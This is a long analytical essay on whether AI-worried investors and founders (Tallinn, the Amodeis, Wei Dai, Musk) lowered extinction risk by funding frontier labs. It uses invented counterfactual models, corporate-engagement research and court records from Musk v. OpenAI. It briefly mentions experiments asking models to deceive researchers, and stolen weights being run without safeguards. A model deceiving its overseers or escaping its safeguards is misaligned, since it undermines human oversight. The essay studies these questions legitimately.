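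Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics. In June 2026 he wrote that transparency laws, export controls on chips and similar measures were not enough, although they had "felt like all that was possible". He thought recent evidence of AI's power and risks had changed that, especially the discovery that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview posed serious risks to cybersecurity. In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking governments to develop the means to enforce a slowdown. This is consistent with his January essay, which objected that nobody could enforce one. But his shift suggests that the inevitability of AI development depends partly on politics, which lab leaders can influence.

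### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders generally agreed with him and his future co-founders that larger models would keep improving, with huge implications for the economy. His group also concluded that such a significant technology needed great care, because developers "grow" models more than they build them and find them hard to control. People familiar with the split told Semafor that the group left in part because it thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety.

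A safety-minded lab at the frontier is supposed to help by studying the best models directly. Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, has called safety research "very, very bottlenecked" by the need to experiment on such models. Asking a model to deceive researchers, for example, reveals little if the model is too weak to deceive anyone. The lab is also supposed to set norms that its rivals feel pressure to follow, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of not releasing models above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published policies of their own. Anthropic may deserve some credit for that, but the leading labs had also been asked to publish such policies before a summit in Britain that autumn.

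Anthropic has described its position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, labs focused on safety should be at the frontier. The forum commenter kouteiheika quoted the passage in December 2025 and replied sarcastically that nothing could be safer than helping the US military kill people. Samin addressed extinction more directly, asking what good it would do for Anthropic to build a system that kills everyone slightly earlier than OpenAI would have.

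Anthropic building the most advanced system first would do no good if that system were just as likely as a competitor's to kill everyone. But if a careful lab's most advanced system had, say, a 10% chance of causing extinction and a careless lab's had a 20% chance, it would matter a great deal which lab got there first, unless competition between them raised both figures. Anthropic and Samin disagree mainly about how much of the danger a careful developer can remove, which nobody has measured.

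### Displacing "money that doesn't care"

Tallinn's argument applies to people who have money but don't run a lab. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in 2023, by which time he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups. A company raising $124 million, as Anthropic was in 2021, has less room for other investors if Tallinn takes a large share. It raises the same amount but has an owner who is more worried about AI.

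Whether this does any good depends on how much of the money other people would have supplied. Imagine an investor whose influence over a lab's leaders would cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. Her money would also let the lab develop AI faster, which would raise the risk by 0.5 points if nobody else would have supplied it. If others would have supplied a share r of the money without her, the same share of the speed-up would have happened anyway, and she is responsible only for the rest:

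Change in extinction risk, in percentage points = 0.5 × (1 − r) − 0.1

| Share others would have supplied | Risk added by faster development | Risk removed by influence | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.05 |

If others are ready to supply 90% of the money, she does some good, and at 70% she does an equal amount of harm. In this invented example, a modest disagreement about other investors could easily change whether she does good or harm. Her influence matters just as much, because if it removed only 0.02 points of risk, others would have to be ready to supply 96% of the money for her to break even.

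A worried investor's influence also matters less if the investor she displaces would have been just as worried. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in the same round as Tallinn. If Moskovitz would have put in more had Tallinn stayed out, Anthropic would have had much the same kind of owner either way, and Tallinn's presence achieved little.

Tallinn has said that Anthropic's founders would certainly have had no more trouble raising as much money without him, perhaps at a better valuation. He thinks they chose investors who were worried about AI to keep venture capitalists' desire for profit from shaping the company's early strategy. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, remembers less interest from investors, who did not yet see AI as a "supersexy, exciting thing". Even after ChatGPT appeared, most traditional venture capitalists stayed away because they feared spending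 billions on a company that would lose to its competitors.

These accounts are compatible, because $124 million is far less than billions. The founders had helped build GPT-3, the best-known language model of its day, and could probably have raised that much from other investors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, invested $500 million about a year after the first round. He too gave money to AI safety causes, and his investment would have been much harder to replace.

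Tallinn now describes his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argues that this is a kind of insurance, since his shares should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work will most need money. In the model, his donations would further reduce risk. But he admits that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so the policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Other safety donors also own a lot of Anthropic. If the company does extremely well, they will all have more to give at once, and each extra dollar will probably achieve less.

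### The objection that a new lab speeds everyone up

Tallinn was never entirely convinced by his own argument. He told Semafor that it was great to have a safety-focused company, but that founding Anthropic was also "proliferation". Another competitor could make every lab hurry, which in the model is a worry about the 0.5 points. The harm from rivals speeding up could be much larger than anything the new lab does itself, and then 90% replacement might not be enough.

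Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, went further in 2025. He argued that Anthropic's founders had been speeding up AI since their days at OpenAI while giving safety as their reason. Much of his evidence comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. By Hao's account, he insisted on training GPT-3 with all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but delay their release to allow time to make them safe. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020 anyway, and other labs noticed.

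Ellen thinks this history undermines the claim that someone else would have done the same. Google had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 was based on, but its executives declined to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. If he is right, Amodei and his colleagues helped start the race they had predicted. Perhaps hardly anyone would have taken their place in 2019, though plenty of investors and companies would have by 2023.

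Ellen says his analysis is not meant to be balanced. An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of its factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but did not go through the claims in detail. Another critic accepted that GPT-3 had sped up AI development but thought Ellen was overrating the value of delay. This critic argued that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work on it, the research will be left to people who don't fear it, and the time gained would not be worth that.

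Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, has defended the fast pace of AI development. He argued that if AI had developed more slowly, hardware would have kept improving in the meantime, and a lab could later have scaled up its models much more abruptly. He guessed that avoiding this did more good than all the extra safety research that a slower pace would have allowed. Ellen answers that labs encourage manufacturers to make more chips by buying more, so racing adds to the hardware that worried Christiano. They disagree about the value of a year's delay, which depends on how much safety researchers could do with it and how suddenly AI would advance afterwards.

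Ellen's case seems stronger against scaling up GPT-3 than against founding Anthropic. By 2021 GPT-3 was public, OpenAI had Microsoft's money, and one more lab probably changed the pace of AI development less than GPT-3 had. But Anthropic's founders can't fairly treat the race as something they had no part in.

### What if every worried investor had declined?

Tallinn might be right that others would have replaced his money, but he might still have made the wrong choice if some of them reasoned as he did. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. An investor who follows it asks what would happen if every investor who shares his reasoning declined to invest, not just if he did.

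Five worried investors, each in the position of the one in the model, can together raise extinction risk even though each is right that her own investment lowers it. If only one declines, others replace 90% of her money, partly because the remaining four put in more, so her investing cuts the risk by 0.05 points. But if all five decline, others replace only 70%. Investing together therefore adds 0.75 points of risk through faster development and removes 0.5 points through influence, a net increase of 0.25 points.

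In a comment on Ellen's critique, Tallinn called this a "fair criticism from the FDT perspective", using the theory's initials. He also said that his investment policy is, in practice, correlated with those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute. He gave the example of Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, who had recently written that he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round to avoid contributing to extinction risk.

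Dai did not want to signal that founding another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour. Anthropic had invited a number of people concerned about AI risk, and he suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He had considered whether it wanted their oversight instead, but as he remembers it, investors like him would have had no votes. The replacement model does not account for the effect of such an endorsement. A venture capitalist could have matched Dai's money, but not his reputation among safety researchers, some of whom may have joined Anthropic because people like him appeared to approve.

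Dai rejects the argument from functional decision theory in this case, although he devised a closely related theory. He says he is very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and he suspects that people differ too much in their values and risk tolerance for one person's choice to reveal much about another's. If he is right, Tallinn may have been deciding for no one but himself, and the 90% figure would stand.

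However, the objection doesn't need an unusual theory. Tallinn discussed the investment with Soares and Yudkowsky around the time he made it. Worried investors could have talked to one another in the same way and agreed to stay out. Tallinn could still reply that a world in which he declined doesn't seem obviously better to him, because he thinks venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. Whether such an agreement would have made a difference then depends on how much of the money would have come from people outside the group. For the $124 million in 2021, most of it probably would have.

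An investor must also judge whether the leaders will keep their word. The forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* includes a summary of a critic's case that Anthropic's leaders misled stakeholders and broke or quietly walked back important safety commitments. A funder who relied on assurances that later lapsed would have reduced risk by less than the 0.1 points she expected from her influence.

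### How much participation counts against a warning

People can sincerely fear extinction from AI and build it without contradicting themselves if they believe that others would otherwise build it about as soon and less carefully. They may be wrong about that without being dishonest. But people who don't care about extinction and want to get rich can make the same argument, so we can learn little about someone's motives from hearing it.

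Suppose that 60% of people who sincerely fear extinction would build or fund a lab if they got the chance, and that 90% of people who only claim to fear it would. A listener who thinks someone is 50% likely to be sincere should lower that to 40% on learning that the person took the chance. This small change would be even smaller if more of the sincere people found the arguments for participating persuasive. Refusing is stronger evidence. It should raise the listener's estimate from 50% to 80%, because 40% of the sincere people refuse but only 10% of the others do.

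That counts in Dai's favour, though less than the later share price might suggest. In 2021 he was giving up a stake in a risky startup. By his account, the round valued Anthropic at $1 billion, and by 2025 the company was planning a round at $170 billion. The earliest public mention of his decision that he can point to is from 2023.

A better test of those who did take part is their attitude to rules that bind every lab. Someone who builds AI only because rivals will build it anyway should welcome an enforceable rule that stops the rivals too. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to narrow an AI safety bill, and gave the bill qualified support only after they had amended it. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that the best thing governments could do was to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models. Anthropic, which he partly owned, would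 have been among the first companies restrained by such a cap.

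## How is influence over a lab's leaders supposed to change its safety practice?

A worried investor who funds a lab hopes to remove more risk through her influence than she adds with her money. She can do that only by changing what the lab does. Her counterfactual influence is the difference between what the lab did and what it would have done without her, so she has none if the chief executive would have made the same decisions anyway.

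The safety decisions that matter most for a lab's leaders concern money, testing, security and delay. Leaders decide how much money and computing power to give safety researchers, who compete with product teams for the same chips. They decide how thoroughly to test a model before release, whether outsiders may take part, and what result would stop the launch. They decide how well to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. They also decide whether to delay or abandon a model.

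Some of these decisions cost far more than others. A lab can double a small safety team without its customers noticing. But losing even 5% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 to a late release would have cost Anthropic $840 million. So persuading a lab to hire ten more safety researchers doesn't show that the same person could persuade it to delay a model.

### The routes to a decision

A funder can gain leverage over a lab by attaching conditions to her money. She might pay in instalments and withhold the next one unless outside testers have examined each new model before release. This works only if the lab needs her money and she can check whether it has met the condition. A promise to take safety seriously is useless as a condition because nobody could show that the lab had broken it. Her leverage is greatest before she signs, and it disappears if another investor offers the same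 sum with no conditions. When Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on its board, it was comfortable with the size of the grant partly because OpenAI had other sources of revenue. That caution is sensible for a charity, but other revenue also makes it easier for a lab to ignore a funder.

Directors and some investors can act without the chief executive's agreement. A director can vote to replace him, and an investor with a contractual veto can block particular actions without a majority. But the rest of the board can outvote a director, and directors get most of their information about the lab from the managers they supervise. Many choices about how to test a model never reach a board. Even a majority may not be able to enforce its decision, as when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

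A friend of a lab's leader can raise a worry over dinner before the leader announces a plan, when changing it would be less embarrassing. The friend needs no shares or title, but the leader must trust him and be willing to act. The leader can agree warmly and then do nothing, which is as easy as signing a statement. Friends may also soften their criticism to protect the friendship, and they compete for the leader's attention with product managers who see him every day.

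Introductions and hiring can affect a lab for longer than any conversation. A funder who introduces a good safety researcher to a lab may help shape its tests for years. But the researcher has to want the job, and managers decide what he works on. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety, but his job there was to make its models more capable. Attracting safety-minded people may therefore help a lab build more capable models faster, as well as make it safer.

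Public criticism works through people whose good opinion the lab needs, such as customers, employees and legislators. It puts the most pressure on a company that markets itself as careful, and much less on one whose customers don't expect caution. A critic also needs to know what the lab is doing, and if she learned it in confidence, she may lose her access by speaking out. The lab may respond by improving its publicity instead of its safety practice.

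Economists call complaining from within "voice" and leaving "exit". A threat to leave works if the lab's leaders want to keep the person and believe she would go. Researchers who are hard to replace can make such a threat, especially as a group. An investor who sells her shares to someone else takes no money out of the lab, and if her concern for safety was unusual, the buyer will probably be less concerned. She also loses whatever say she had, so threatening to sell is usually more useful than selling.

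### From a conversation to a lasting change

Suppose an investor wants a lab to hold back a new model until outside testers have finished testing it. She has to reach the chief executive, raise the matter before the launch is settled, and persuade him. He then has to delay the launch, perhaps over the objections of his board or his head of product, and keep to the delay when a rival releases something better. The chances below are invented, and each assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

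| Step | How it can fail | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The leader doesn't take her call | 90% | 90% |
| Raising the matter in time | She hears about the launch too late | 50% | 45% |
| Persuading the leader | He thinks the existing tests are enough | 40% | 18% |
| Changing the decision | Colleagues or partners overrule him | 50% | 9% |
| Keeping it changed | A rival's release makes the lab hurry | 50% | 4.5% |

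Her overall chance is 4.5%, even though no single step is hopeless. Raising her access from 90% to 100% would lift that chance only to 5%, while hearing about every launch in time would double it to 9%. An investor who already knows the chief executive well should therefore put more effort into securing a right to early information than into becoming a closer friend.

The multiplication is correct only if each percentage assumes success at the earlier steps. People often estimate the steps separately and multiply the averages, but the result can be badly wrong because the same facts about a leader affect several steps. Suppose half of all leaders are receptive to safety arguments, with chances of 70%, 80% and 80% at the last three steps, and the other half are unreceptive, with chances of 10%, 20% and 20%. The averages are still 40%, 50% and 50%. But a leader whom the investor persuades is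 probably one of the receptive ones, so he is more likely than average to act and to hold firm. Her overall chance is about 10%, more than twice what the averages suggest.

The steps can also work against each other. A leader who gives way easily to an investor may give way as easily to the next person who visits him. If only 20% of the changed decisions lasted, the total would fall from 4.5% to 1.8%. Someone might have excellent access because she never raises anything awkward.

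Trying repeatedly helps less than it seems to. If ten attempts were independent, each with a 4.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 37% of the time. But an investor who asks the same chief executive ten times, under the same commercial pressure, may well fail every time for the same reason.

A funder may reasonably accept odds like these. Open Philanthropy explained the size of its grant partly by its willingness to pay for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". If a changed decision would cut extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points, a 4.5% chance of changing it gives an expected cut of 0.009 points. For about 8 billion people, that is equivalent to saving 720,000 lives. A $30 million grant would then cost about $42 per life, which would be very cheap for any charity.

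By the same reasoning, small chances of harm matter too. If the grant also had a 1% chance of speeding up AI enough to add one percentage point of extinction risk, the expected harm would be 0.01 points, slightly more than the expected benefit. The benefit is also easy to overestimate. If an investor expects her influence to cut extinction risk by 0.1 points overall, and she has a 4.5% chance of changing one decision, that decision would have to cut the risk by about 2.2 points, which is a lot to expect of a single decision at a single lab.

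### What investors achieve at ordinary companies

Nobody has measured how likely such influence is to work at AI labs, but economists have studied investors who press ordinary companies to change. In *Active Ownership*, Karakaş (2015) describes a study he did with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li, using the records of a large asset manager that raised environmental, social and governance issues with firms. The records covered 2,152 sequences of contact with 613 US public companies between 1999 and 2009, each on one issue at one firm. The firms made the change the manager wanted in 18% of the sequences. The rate was 24% for corporate governance but 13% for environmental and social issues, which also took more contacts. Success took nearly a year and a half on average.

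In the invented example, an investor who has raised the matter in time has a 20% chance of changing the decision and a 10% chance of changing it for good. Those figures are not absurd compared with the asset manager's record, though delaying a frontier model would cost far more than most of what the asset manager asked for.

Investors seem to have more success when they act together. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) studied 31 projects in which 224 investment organisations approached 960 listed firms through the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network founded with United Nations support. Each approach involved 26 investors on average, and 52.7% succeeded. The network had given 15 of the projects a lead investor, and their success rate was 23–31% higher after allowing for differences between the firms and between the groups of investors. Success was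 also more common when the lead investor came from the same country as the firm. The two studies counted different requests by different investors, so the gap between 18% and 52.7% does not measure the effect of acting together. But it would make sense for worried investors in a lab to agree on one request and choose one person to pursue it.

Success rates like these can exaggerate influence, because they include changes that companies would have made anyway. An asset manager that talks to a firm's executives can find out what they already plan and then ask for it. To avoid this problem, Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, ran an experiment with an index provider, a firm that compiles lists of shares that many investment funds copy. They randomly chose 300 of 1,227 companies, and the provider's chief executive wrote to the chair of each. He encouraged the companies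 to commit to a climate target that met an independent body's criteria, and pointed out that they needed one to stay in the provider's climate indices.

A year later, 21.0% of the companies that received a letter had committed, against 15.7% of the rest. Among 300 recipients, about 63 committed, but about 47 would have done so without a letter. Crediting the letters with all 63 commitments would overstate the provider's influence about fourfold. The letters increased commitments by an estimated third, with a 90% confidence interval of 6% to 64%.

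The change seems to have lasted. In *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, Kölbel and Heeb (2024) report a difference in commitments of 6.4 percentage points within two years, and about 18% lower reported carbon emissions after four. The emissions difference is surprisingly large, since only about one letter in 16 produced an extra commitment. Either many firms cut emissions without making a commitment, or the estimate is too high.

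Heeb and Kölbel warn against extrapolating too far from their experiment. The request was specific and affordable, came in a high-profile letter, and meant the company would lose something definite by refusing. They also left out 63 companies that a much larger coalition of investors was already pressing, so the results don't apply to the biggest emitters.

Other research suggests that investors succeed most easily where their pressure is least needed. In *Private Shareholder Engagements on Material ESG Issues*, Bauer, Derwall and Tissen (2023) studied private approaches to 2,465 listed firms and found that investors succeeded more often on issues that affect a firm's finances. In *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance*, Barko, Cremers and Renneboog examined 847 completed cases and found success more likely at firms that already had good ratings. If labs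 behave in the same way, investors will find it easier to get better security, which business customers also want, than a costly delay. They will also find it easier to influence a careful lab than a reckless one.

### How much does the person at the top matter?

Persuading a chief executive is worth the effort only if companies behave differently under different chief executives. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tested this by following about 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two of about 600 large US firms between 1969 and 1999. If a manager's first firm made unusually many acquisitions while he was there, and his second firm started doing the same when he arrived, he might be the cause.

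Bertrand and Schoar first statistically modelled each company policy, such as borrowing or research spending, using the firm's usual behaviour, its finances and the year. They then added the identity of the managers. After adjusting for the extra variables, this raised the share of variation explained by more than four percentage points on average, including 11 points for acquisitions and five for research spending. They also repeated the test as if each manager had joined his second firm three years earlier, and the link with policy at his first firm almost vanished. The new policies therefore seem to have begun when the manager arrived. But Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured what managers cause, because boards don't choose managers at random. A board that already wants to buy other companies may hire someone known for buying them.

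A later replication attempt casts doubt on even the modest result. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, mostly found weaker effects. They then randomly reassigned managers in the data to firms where they had never worked, which should have made the effects disappear. The invented careers generally explained company policy as well as the real ones did, so much of the original pattern may be a statistical accident. They do not conclude that managers have no effect, and suggest that a manager's style may be too complex to show up in financial statements. Financial statements might miss a decision to run another month of safety tests, for example.

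Investors may influence a company's practices more than its managers do. In *What drives corporate ESG* (2026), Vicente Bermejo and his colleagues found that the identity of a company's institutional investors predicted its environmental, social and governance performance better than anything else they compared, including the identity of its managers. An earlier version used data on 5,311 companies, 7,742 chief executives and 7,456 investors, according to Board Agenda. Investors who care about the environment also choose to buy shares in cleaner companies, and the 2026 study found signs of both this choice and influence. The investment blog post *Engagement works* therefore goes too far in citing the earlier version to show that investors who press companies drive 40–50% of the variation in their practices. Similarly, people worried about AI invested in Anthropic partly because its founders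 were already worried, so Anthropic's caution is not, by itself, evidence that its investors made it careful.

### Why labs may be different

Investors in an ordinary listed company can often vote together against its directors, or threaten to. That threat is much weaker at Anthropic, where the founders together hold a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters, and at Google DeepMind, which has only one owner. *Chains of influence*, by Marti, Chuah and Gond, notes that companies in "company-centric" settings face limited pressure from institutional investors and often lag behind global sustainability standards. Labs with powerful founders may be in a similar position.

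The leading labs can also raise enormous sums from many sources. If an investor had threatened to withhold $100 million from Anthropic in late 2026, that would have been less than a thousandth of what the company had already raised. Investor pressure is also slow. The asset manager took nearly a year and a half, on average, to succeed with its targets, and by then a lab may have replaced the model that worried the investor.

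Founder control weakens shareholders but could make private persuasion more powerful. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) found that managers had a stronger effect on their firms' exposure to market-wide swings in smaller firms and in those without an independent board, where managers have more influence. *Managerial Style and Attention* (Dessein and Santos) offers a theoretical reason to expect large differences between leaders in complex businesses. Managers there can't attend to everything, so they concentrate on what they already understand, and small differences in expertise can lead firms to behave very differently. A chief executive who understands alignment research might therefore run a very different lab from one who mainly understands sales.

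The corporate research probably overstates what an ordinary shareholder could achieve at a lab, but it may understate what a founder's trusted friend could. It can't settle the question, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and each has an unusual structure. The best evidence has to come from particular cases.

### What would count as evidence of influence

A good case that someone changed a lab's safety practice needs a dated request, a decision that changed afterwards, a loss to the lab, and no other cause that would have been sufficient. Suppose an investor emails a chief executive on 3 March to ask for six more weeks of testing. A week later the lab moves its launch from April to the middle of May, and it loses a large customer as a result. If the model had not failed a test, the lab had enough chips to launch on time, and no government had asked for a delay, it would be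 reasonable to give the investor much of the credit.

People tend to overstate what they foresaw, so an email from before the decision is much better evidence than an interview given years later. The request should also be specific, since someone who has urged caution for a decade can claim credit for any cautious act. A meeting or a friendly reply does not count as a decision. Open Philanthropy set itself a similar standard when it planned to ask whether its partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

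If a safety measure requires a lab to give something up, the lab is less likely to have wanted it anyway. Labs sometimes adopt cheap measures for publicity or because customers ask for them, but few would give up a large customer without a strong reason. A good suggestion may require no sacrifice and still be new to the lab, but then the rest of the evidence has to be stronger.

Other causes are the hardest to rule out. If a regulator had demanded the same six-week delay, the lab would have delayed its model without the investor's email, and her counterfactual influence would be zero even if the email convinced the chief executive. The British government asked AI labs for safety policies in 2023, which makes it similarly hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced its rivals.

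Private influence may leave no emails or minutes, so it may have been real even when the evidence falls short of this standard. The people who could supply the missing evidence often have reasons to slant their accounts. An investor may want to justify her investment, and a chief executive may prefer to say that he acted on principle. An investor can also deserve only part of the credit for a change. If the lab would have adopted the same tests a year later without her, her influence added one year of testing, which could matter a great deal if the lab released a dangerous model during that year.

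## What did Elon Musk's warnings and relationships change?

Few people have had a better chance to influence AI labs than Elon Musk. He started warning about AI early, could afford to fund a laboratory, and was close friends with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. His lawsuit against OpenAI put private emails and sworn testimony on the public record, so outsiders can compare what he asked for at the time with what he now says he wanted.

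### DeepMind and the quarrel with Larry Page

Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014. That June he told CNBC that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to earn a return. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Musk's stake was $5 million, and he tried but failed to raise money to stop the sale. Rich people often own small stakes in promising startups, so the investment is weak evidence that he feared AI. His attempt to stop the sale is better evidence that he cared who controlled the technology, but he might have cared because he feared AI or because he wanted to control it himself.

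Musk testified that he once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans (quoted in Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). Musk dated the conversation to 2015, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

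A second witness, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, supports part of Musk's account. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes an argument in which Page accused Musk of speciesism, and he writes that Page saw digital life as the natural next step in evolution. But he remembers Page as confident that things would turn out well, which is very different from saying that human extinction would be fine. Only Musk reports that remark, the most damning one attributed to Page. Tegmark isn't neutral, since Musk gave his institute $10 million in 2015, but he published his account years before the lawsuit.

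The friendship gave Musk access that few investors get. TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that Fortune included the pair on a 2016 list of business leaders who were secretly best friends. Yet no known decision at Google changed because of their arguments. Google did set up a safety council for DeepMind, but DeepMind's founders had asked for it when they sold the company. The council met at SpaceX in 2015 with Musk present, and Isaacson quotes Musk's chief of staff as saying that Musk came away thinking it was worthless.

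### What Musk gave OpenAI

Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. Sam Altman had his own reasons for starting it, as his May 2015 email to Musk shows. A month later Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" at the new lab, and Musk replied that he agreed with everything. Altman may have chosen those words to please Musk, but his worry about AI didn't come from Musk.

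Musk's larger contribution was to make the lab credible. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* concludes from the trial exhibits that he largely drafted OpenAI's mission and heavily influenced its early structure. According to Fortune (2024), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion so they wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

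Musk testified that he gave OpenAI about $38 million in donations and rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI has put his total at less than $45 million and other donors' at more than $90 million, so he supplied at most a third of the money. He got no shares in return, which is some evidence that he believed in the project. But the sum was well under 1% of his fortune, too small a sacrifice to show whether he was motivated by fear of AI or by competitiveness.

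His private messages are more useful evidence of his motives. He wrote to his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to The Verge (2024), and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In February 2016 he guessed that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He had no AI company of his own to promote, and he was writing to people who already agreed with him, so he probably did fear what DeepMind might build. But he also wrote that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped", which someone who simply hated losing to Google might also have written. Telling fear from rivalry requires finding a moment when making AI safe and winning the race called for different actions.

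### The fight over control

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donors would pay for. After one of their systems beat top players at the video game Dota 2, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails that followed in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. It chose them to embarrass an opponent in court, but they are Musk's own words.

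The founders agreed to create a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted most of the shares and to be chief executive. He had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation for the purpose. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He proposed that he would appoint four directors and his co-founders would appoint three. The board would later grow to perhaps 16 members, leaving him with a quarter of the votes.

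This plan makes sense if Musk wanted control only long enough to keep a dangerous technology away from worse people. But he also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could have blocked a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have stopped the board from growing and kept their majority. That flaw is clear from the proposal itself, without relying on Altman, who had a company to defend when he testified. Altman said that Musk refused to sign a contract to give up control, and that when the co-founders asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk said that maybe he should pass control to his children.

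On 20 September, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Musk had warned that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship. They shared that concern, and said it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for their startup.

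A reporter at PC Gamer who read the case documents thought control was the one area where OpenAI's leaders seemed to have a strong case. But their motives were mixed. According to Local News Matters, Brockman asked himself in his journal in August 2017, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Musk's lawyer pointed to other entries suggesting Brockman knew that a for-profit company would break assurances to Musk and make Brockman and Altman "liars". So it was reasonable for Musk to suspect that his donations were paying for someone else's startup, even though he had tried to own most of it himself.

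In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he wanted to fold it into his car company, Tesla. They refused, and he left the board in February. Josh Achiam, a safety researcher, testified that Musk told staff at his farewell meeting that he wanted to go his own way and move faster. According to Local News Matters, Achiam objected that racing to build artificial general intelligence was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a "jackass".

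Musk denied it on the stand, The Verge reports, though Achiam's colleagues had bought him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam worked for the defendant, so his testimony deserves some skepticism. But Musk's emails from the same period are consistent with Achiam's account of the race, though they don't confirm the insult. Musk pressed for computing power, talent and urgency, and he did not ask for a safety test, a larger safety team or the right to block a release in any of the emails that OpenAI published from these years. He thought that a DeepMind victory would be a catastrophe, so he could sincerely have considered speed a safety measure. In that case, he would have had little patience with colleagues who wanted to slow down, however much he feared AI.

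OpenAI offered Musk shares when it created its for-profit arm in 2019, and he declined. In December 2018 he had put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to the competition with Google at "0%. Not 1%", so by his own estimate he was giving up almost nothing, although OpenAI is now valued at $852 billion.

### From the pause letter to xAI

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter he signed came out. Although critics see hypocrisy in the timing, he could have complied with the letter without delaying xAI, because it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. xAI's first model, Grok-1, came out that November and scored below GPT-4 on xAI's own comparison. A six-month pause would have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful model and helped xAI catch up.

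He had been warning about AI for nearly nine years by then, so he may well have signed out of fear. But people who only wanted time to catch up would have signed too. His support for California's AI safety bill in August 2024 is better evidence of sincerity. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions and be able to shut the models down. It would have covered xAI as well as OpenAI, which opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill, so xAI never had to comply, but Musk couldn't have counted on a veto when he endorsed it.

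Musk was less committed to safeguards in xAI's own legal structure. The company began as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024, within about three months of Musk first suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. He acknowledged in court that xAI is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

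### Safety practice at a lab Musk controls

Musk runs xAI himself, so he has not had to persuade someone like Larry Page or Sam Altman there. When he launched the company, he argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible about the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. This is a hope about how a system would behave, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it before building something dangerous. Musk also took on Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser.

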